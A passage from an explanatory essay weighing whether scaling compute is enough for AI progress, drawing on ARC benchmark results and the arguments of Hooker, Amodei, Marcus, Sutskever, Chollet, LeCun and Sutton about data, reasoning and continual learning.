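| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
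| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning effort generally helped a lot, although the model did worse with low effort than with none. The run with maximum effort was also the cheapest, perhaps because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. With OpenAI's context management, the amount of effort hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort and OpenAI's system than with maximum effort and the standard harness. On the games that Astra solved with both systems, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's.

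With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on the non-public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. That improvement came from the newer model, and OpenAI has not said how much of it was due to more compute. Better handling of the model's memory then raised Astra's score to 99.9%. News reports often compare this figure with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different setups. Sol also gained from similar memory settings but reached only 38.3%, on the public games, so good memory was most valuable to the model that already played well.

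## The case that scale alone is not enough, and the replies

In the ARC-AGI-3 results, better memory software often did more for a model than extra reasoning, and critics of scaling can cite such results. But "scale is not enough" can mean three different things:

1. Scale alone did not produce the progress so far.
2. Scaling the present methods will soon stop paying.
3. The present methods will never reach human-level intelligence, however much compute developers use.

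A person can hold one of these without the others. Returns to compute could stay good until 2040 and still lead only to machines that excel at exams and can't learn a new job. The best-known critics disagree with different parts of the case for scale:

| Critic | Scale alone produced the progress so far | Scaling will keep paying | Scaling can reach human-level intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sara Hooker | Denies | Doubts, for larger models | Leaves open |
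| Gary Marcus | Denies | Doubts | Denies |
| Ilya Sutskever | Credits scale for 2020–2025 | Accepts | Doubts |
| François Chollet | Denies | Doubts, for pre-training | Denies |
| Yann LeCun | – | Doubts | Denies |
| Richard Sutton | Credits human text as well | Doubts, once text runs out | Denies |

### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), an essay mainly about progress so far, Hooker argues that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. Her examples are Llama 3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as training on instructions and human preferences, distillation, step-by-step reasoning, and looking up documents before answering.

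Comparing parameters alone can mislead, because a small model trained on a great deal of text may take as much compute as a large one. The 6*ND* rule and the corrected Chinchilla formula give these figures:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.02 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.93 |
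| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.00 |

Llama 3 8B took about a fifth of Falcon's compute but almost twice BLOOM's, so a small model that beats BLOOM may have used more compute. The last column still supports Hooker. With the same text and equally good methods, Llama 3 8B should have been the worst of the three at predicting text, so its strong test results must come partly from better data, better methods or post-training. The prediction is rough, because Meta trained this model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than in the experiments behind the formula. The ranking also depends on the test, and Falcon is still slightly ahead on MMLU by the developers' own figures.

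Hooker's broader evidence comes from a public leaderboard. Her lecture slides, *The changing space of optimization*, include a chart from her 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. The chart compares the best model under 13 billion parameters on each date with all the larger models that scored lower, so it sets the best small models against the weaker large ones. Hooker acknowledges in the same slides that the largest models rank highest on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Small models have overtaken many older large ones, but the newest large ones were still ahead.

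Hooker also argues that large networks are wasteful. Researchers removed 90% of the parameters of one image network after training, and it lost only about 3% of its performance. The losses fell mostly on rare examples, so she concludes that developers use enormous resources to learn a small number of unusual cases. That is a fair criticism, but unusual cases can be valuable, because people are more likely to consult a model about a rare disease or an obscure programming error than about something everybody knows.

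### What Amodei means by scale

Dario Amodei is one of the best-known believers in scaling, yet his own list of what matters goes well beyond compute. He wrote it in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017, and repeated it in Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview of February 2026. Clever techniques matter little, he argues, compared with seven things:

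- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal
- two conditions, normalization and conditioning, that keep the numbers inside the network stable

Amodei therefore doesn't hold the strict scale-alone claim. His list includes many improvements that other researchers count as better data or better algorithms. For example, filtering web pages improves data quality, and the more precise arithmetic that raised the ceiling in Khatri's reinforcement learning experiments made training more stable. Amodei and Hooker disagree more about what counts as scaling than about what has worked.

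In the 2026 interview, Amodei said that he had seen little that conflicts with the hypothesis and that reinforcement learning shows the same pattern as pre-training. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize as developers move from mathematics contests to many kinds of task, much as pre-training did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it generalized poorly. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices.

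The list is weak because it can accommodate almost any success. Training on checkable answers fits under "a training objective that can keep scaling", but so would many methods that failed, and the list contained no method for building o1. The hypothesis would be in doubt if a new network design brought large gains while everything on the list stayed the same. The Transformer comes close to being such a design, since its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in controlled experiments. Amodei could reply that the Transformer mainly made it easier to use more compute, but researchers still had to invent it.

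### Whether the returns are running out

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. They also measure how well a model predicts words, which he considers very different from understanding. Models larger than GPT-3 had begun to do poorly on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, so he thought deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. In one of his tests, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

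Marcus relied partly on DeepMind's study of Gopher and a Google study of a chatbot called LaMDA. Neither is good evidence of a lasting limit. Weeks after his essay, the Chinchilla study traced much of Gopher's weakness to a shortage of training text. Google's researchers found that increasing LaMDA's size alone improved its safety and accuracy less than its fluency, but that training on human-labelled examples and letting the model consult outside sources helped considerably. Marcus was right that larger models alone would not fix these faults, but he was too quick to suspect that the whole approach was near its limit.

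Later models support this. METR found that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about 5 minutes, and that by late 2025 the best models had the same success rate on tasks that take almost 5 hours. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that his essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. That claim is still open. His warning about diminishing returns was wrong if it meant that models would soon stop getting much better. Otherwise it is harder to judge, because the scaling formula itself predicts diminishing returns.

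Marcus's remedy was hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as in algebra. He cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely rule-based program beat the best neural network by about three to one. The investor Dubach notes in a blog post, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, that leading laboratories now connect their models to Python interpreters, which are also symbolic tools. Reinforcement learning often uses an ordinary program to check the model's answers. Marcus can fairly count both in his favour. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero raised its contest score fivefold without using such tools when it answered, so a large improvement in mathematical reasoning did not require explicit symbols.

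Optimists have made bad forecasts too. Marcus recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton wanted hospitals to stop training radiologists because deep learning would surpass them within five years. By 2022 deep learning had not replaced any radiologists. Amodei made a better prediction in 2023, that within three years an hour's conversation with a model would be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person. Patel agreed that this had come true, but he had assumed that such a system would also automate much office work, and it hadn't. That gives some support to Marcus's complaint that the field measures the wrong things.

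According to Dubach, Marcus also argues that anyone could see the improvements from GPT-1 through GPT-4, while the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took careful measurement to detect. This is weak evidence about the returns to larger training runs, because OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

Hooker's more recent forecast is easier to test. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, quotes her prediction that most laboratories won't quadruple the size of their models each year, mainly because of "saturation in the architecture". She may be right about size, but for a different reason. When developers balance model size and training text well, four times the compute calls for a model only about twice as large, so compute could keep growing at its historical rate without model size quadrupling. Hooker doesn't oppose using compute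 in general, and says that compute used for answering gives much more benefit per unit than compute used for pre-training. She and Amodei both have a financial interest in whether scale is enough. Hooker's new company, Adaption Labs, is trying to build models that adapt to a task without any change to their parameters.

Scaling laws are of limited help here because they predict loss better than useful abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern. This supports Hooker's criticism of the laws, but scale can still improve performance in ways they don't predict.

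Ilya Sutskever's criticism drew particular attention because he had done so much to promote scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) says he divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. Many readers took this to mean that scaling had stopped working. The Decoder (2025) reports that he then clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. In the interview, he had said he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

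Sutskever's change of mind isn't strong evidence by itself. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl noted that many insiders had suddenly switched from praising larger models to praising longer reasoning. They thought it was too early to declare model scaling dead. At the time, Sutskever was calling the 2010s the age of scaling, but he later called the same decade an age of research.

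Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that improvements came increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, though more compute for the initial training still helped. The initial training therefore supplies a smaller share of the gain than before, but nobody outside the AI companies can measure how much smaller. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that growth could continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but that the current approach might equally reach its natural limits by then.

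### Tests designed to resist scale

François Chollet made his criticism testable in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a task through enough practice or built-in knowledge, as with Deep Blue in chess. Chollet therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed.

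He built the first ARC test on this idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, and another to continue a line until it hits a wall. People solve most of the puzzles without training, and memorised facts help little.

Larger pre-trained models made almost no progress on the test for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, although GPT-4 was trained with about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%. It scored 88% when given 172 times as much compute for answering.

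Chollet and his colleagues had a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, ready by March 2025. They checked that at least two people had solved every puzzle within two attempts. In May 2025, the best AI score was about 3%. By September 2026, the best score in OpenAI's own table was 95.0%.

Both sides cite this result as support. Chollet's supporters point out that four years of larger pre-training runs had barely raised the score, and that it rose only when models learned to work through an unfamiliar puzzle before answering. Supporters of scaling reply that reinforcement learning and long reasoning use compute too. They add that Chollet designed the test to resist scale and that it lasted a year and a half.

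As with reasoning models in general, the answer depends on what counts as scale. The record is strong evidence that larger pre-training runs alone were not enough, but it fits the advice in "The Bitter Lesson". It is also strong evidence against the view that neural networks could never do this kind of abstract reasoning.

It is less clear whether the models now learn efficiently, which was Chollet's original question. A person who sees the test for the first time has only a few examples of each rule, while a model may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles. In December 2025, the ARC Prize organisation reported that Google's Gemini 3 used the right colours in its reasoning, even though the puzzles reach a model as grids of digits and the instructions did not explain which digit stood for which colour. Its training data therefore very probably included ARC puzzles. If practice explains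 much of the 95.0%, the score measures skill more than the ability to acquire it.

A very small network gives further evidence that practice and design matter. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, trained a network with only 7 million parameters on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. The network improves its answer repeatedly before giving it. It scored about 45% on the first ARC test and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than double the best large models of May 2025. It can only solve such puzzles, so it can't replace a language model. But its result shows that a good score on this kind of test doesn't require great scale or prove general intelligence.

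The organisers' next test, ARC-AGI-3, used games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it, depending on how the software handled the model's memory. Chollet's tests have repeatedly included tasks that the models of the day could not do, but later models have usually managed them before long.

### Arguments that something basic is missing

In a survey published in 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of the researchers who answered the question thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them from universities.

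Respondents were not asked whether scaling explained past progress or would keep bringing improvements, so the 76% is not evidence on either point. "Current AI approaches" is also vague. A respondent who had only larger pre-training runs in mind could change their answer after seeing what reasoning models can do, without the first answer having been wrong. Experts had also underestimated language models before, though they may have learned from that.

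Yann LeCun has two main arguments, one of them mathematical. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each token, and the errors are independent and can't be repaired, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. On this view, long answers are bound to fail, and a larger model can only make them run longer before they do.

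Reasoning models have refuted the argument in this form. They often write more than 10,000 tokens and then give the right answer, because they can notice a mistake and go back to correct it. Errors still accumulate in practice, however. Bengio and colleagues list recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the remaining difficulties for leading systems.

LeCun also argues that text is the wrong thing to learn from. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes systems that learn a model of the world, largely from video, and use it to plan. They would predict the important features of what happens next and ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. Bengio and colleagues also report that current models have trouble counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space, which gives this criticism some support. But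 developers already train language models on pictures and video, and it's uncertain whether fixing these faults requires a different kind of system or more of the same training.

Richard Sutton still believes in compute but objects to how language models learn, which surprised people who had read "The Bitter Lesson" as an argument for them. He told Patel in September 2025 that these models learn to imitate what people say rather than learning from the consequences of their own actions, so they have no goal in the world and no way of finding out whether they were right. He agrees that they use enormous compute, but they also depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to eventually overtake them, just as other systems overtook those built on hand-written knowledge.

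Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks answers part of this objection. R1-Zero tried out its own solutions and learned which ones worked, so it had a goal and a source of truth. But DeepSeek chose the problems, and the learning ended before anyone used the model. Patel raised a related objection with Amodei, which he called his own paraphrase of Sutton. It was that a system that learned as people do would not need specially built exercises to learn to use Excel or a web browser, so companies that build such exercises may be scaling the wrong thing.

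Amodei answered that the aim is to produce general ability rather than teach every skill separately. He expects a broad collection of exercises to do this, as a broad collection of text did for GPT-2. He said that Anthropic already sees substantial improvement carry over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements. He also admitted a small remaining doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. The published evidence is mixed at best, because the large gains from reinforcement learning have been in mathematics and code, while scores on tests of knowledge have changed much less.

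### Learning from little, and learning on the job

Scaling has done least to address the criticism that models learn inefficiently. Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever thinks the second student will have the better career, and that today's models are a more extreme version of the first.

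The difference in the amount of text is enormous. By the age of about 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 100,000 times as much. LeCun has pointed out that text isn't a child's only source, though. On his estimate, the eyes send the brain about 20 million bytes a second. Over the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, this makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

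almost 20 times as much as Llama 3's training text. Most of it is repetitive, however, and blind children also learn to speak and reason. The amount of visual data can't be the whole explanation for how quickly people learn.

Amodei calls the difference a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. Human brains start with a structure that evolution shaped, while a language model starts from random numbers, so he places pre-training somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. A finished model can also learn quickly from what its users show it. Some models can take in a million tokens of instructions and examples at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. But this learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is lost in the next conversation unless software stores and restores it.

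That limitation matters most in work that people learn on the job. Patel gave the example of his video editors, who come to understand his taste and his audience over six months. When he asks a model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he has no way to help it improve as he would with an employee. Amodei replied that people rarely complain about this with programming tools, because the model can read the whole code base before it starts. Patel thinks programming is a special case, because much of what a newcomer needs is already written in the code.

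Even in programming, the written record may not be enough. Patel cited a study in which experienced developers, working on projects they knew well, felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since, so the result no longer measures what models can do. It still shows that users' impressions are poor evidence of what models can do.

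Several new companies aim to build systems that keep learning after training, an ability researchers call continual learning. Hooker describes it as probably the most important problem she has worked on. Kahn reports that Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, and David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, have each founded a company that may also lead to such systems. Their decisions suggest that some experienced researchers expect to need new methods, but neither company has yet produced a result that settles the question.

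The best evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra improved greatly when software preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. Its parameters did not change, so better memory can partly substitute for continual learning. But each game is short compared with a job, and its rules do not depend on a particular employer's taste.

Amodei thinks longer inputs and general skill may be enough for most purposes. In February 2026, he also saw a good chance that someone would solve continual learning itself within a year or two. He guessed that there were roughly even odds of Patel's example, an AI editor as good as a human with six months' experience, arriving in one to three years, or by early 2029.
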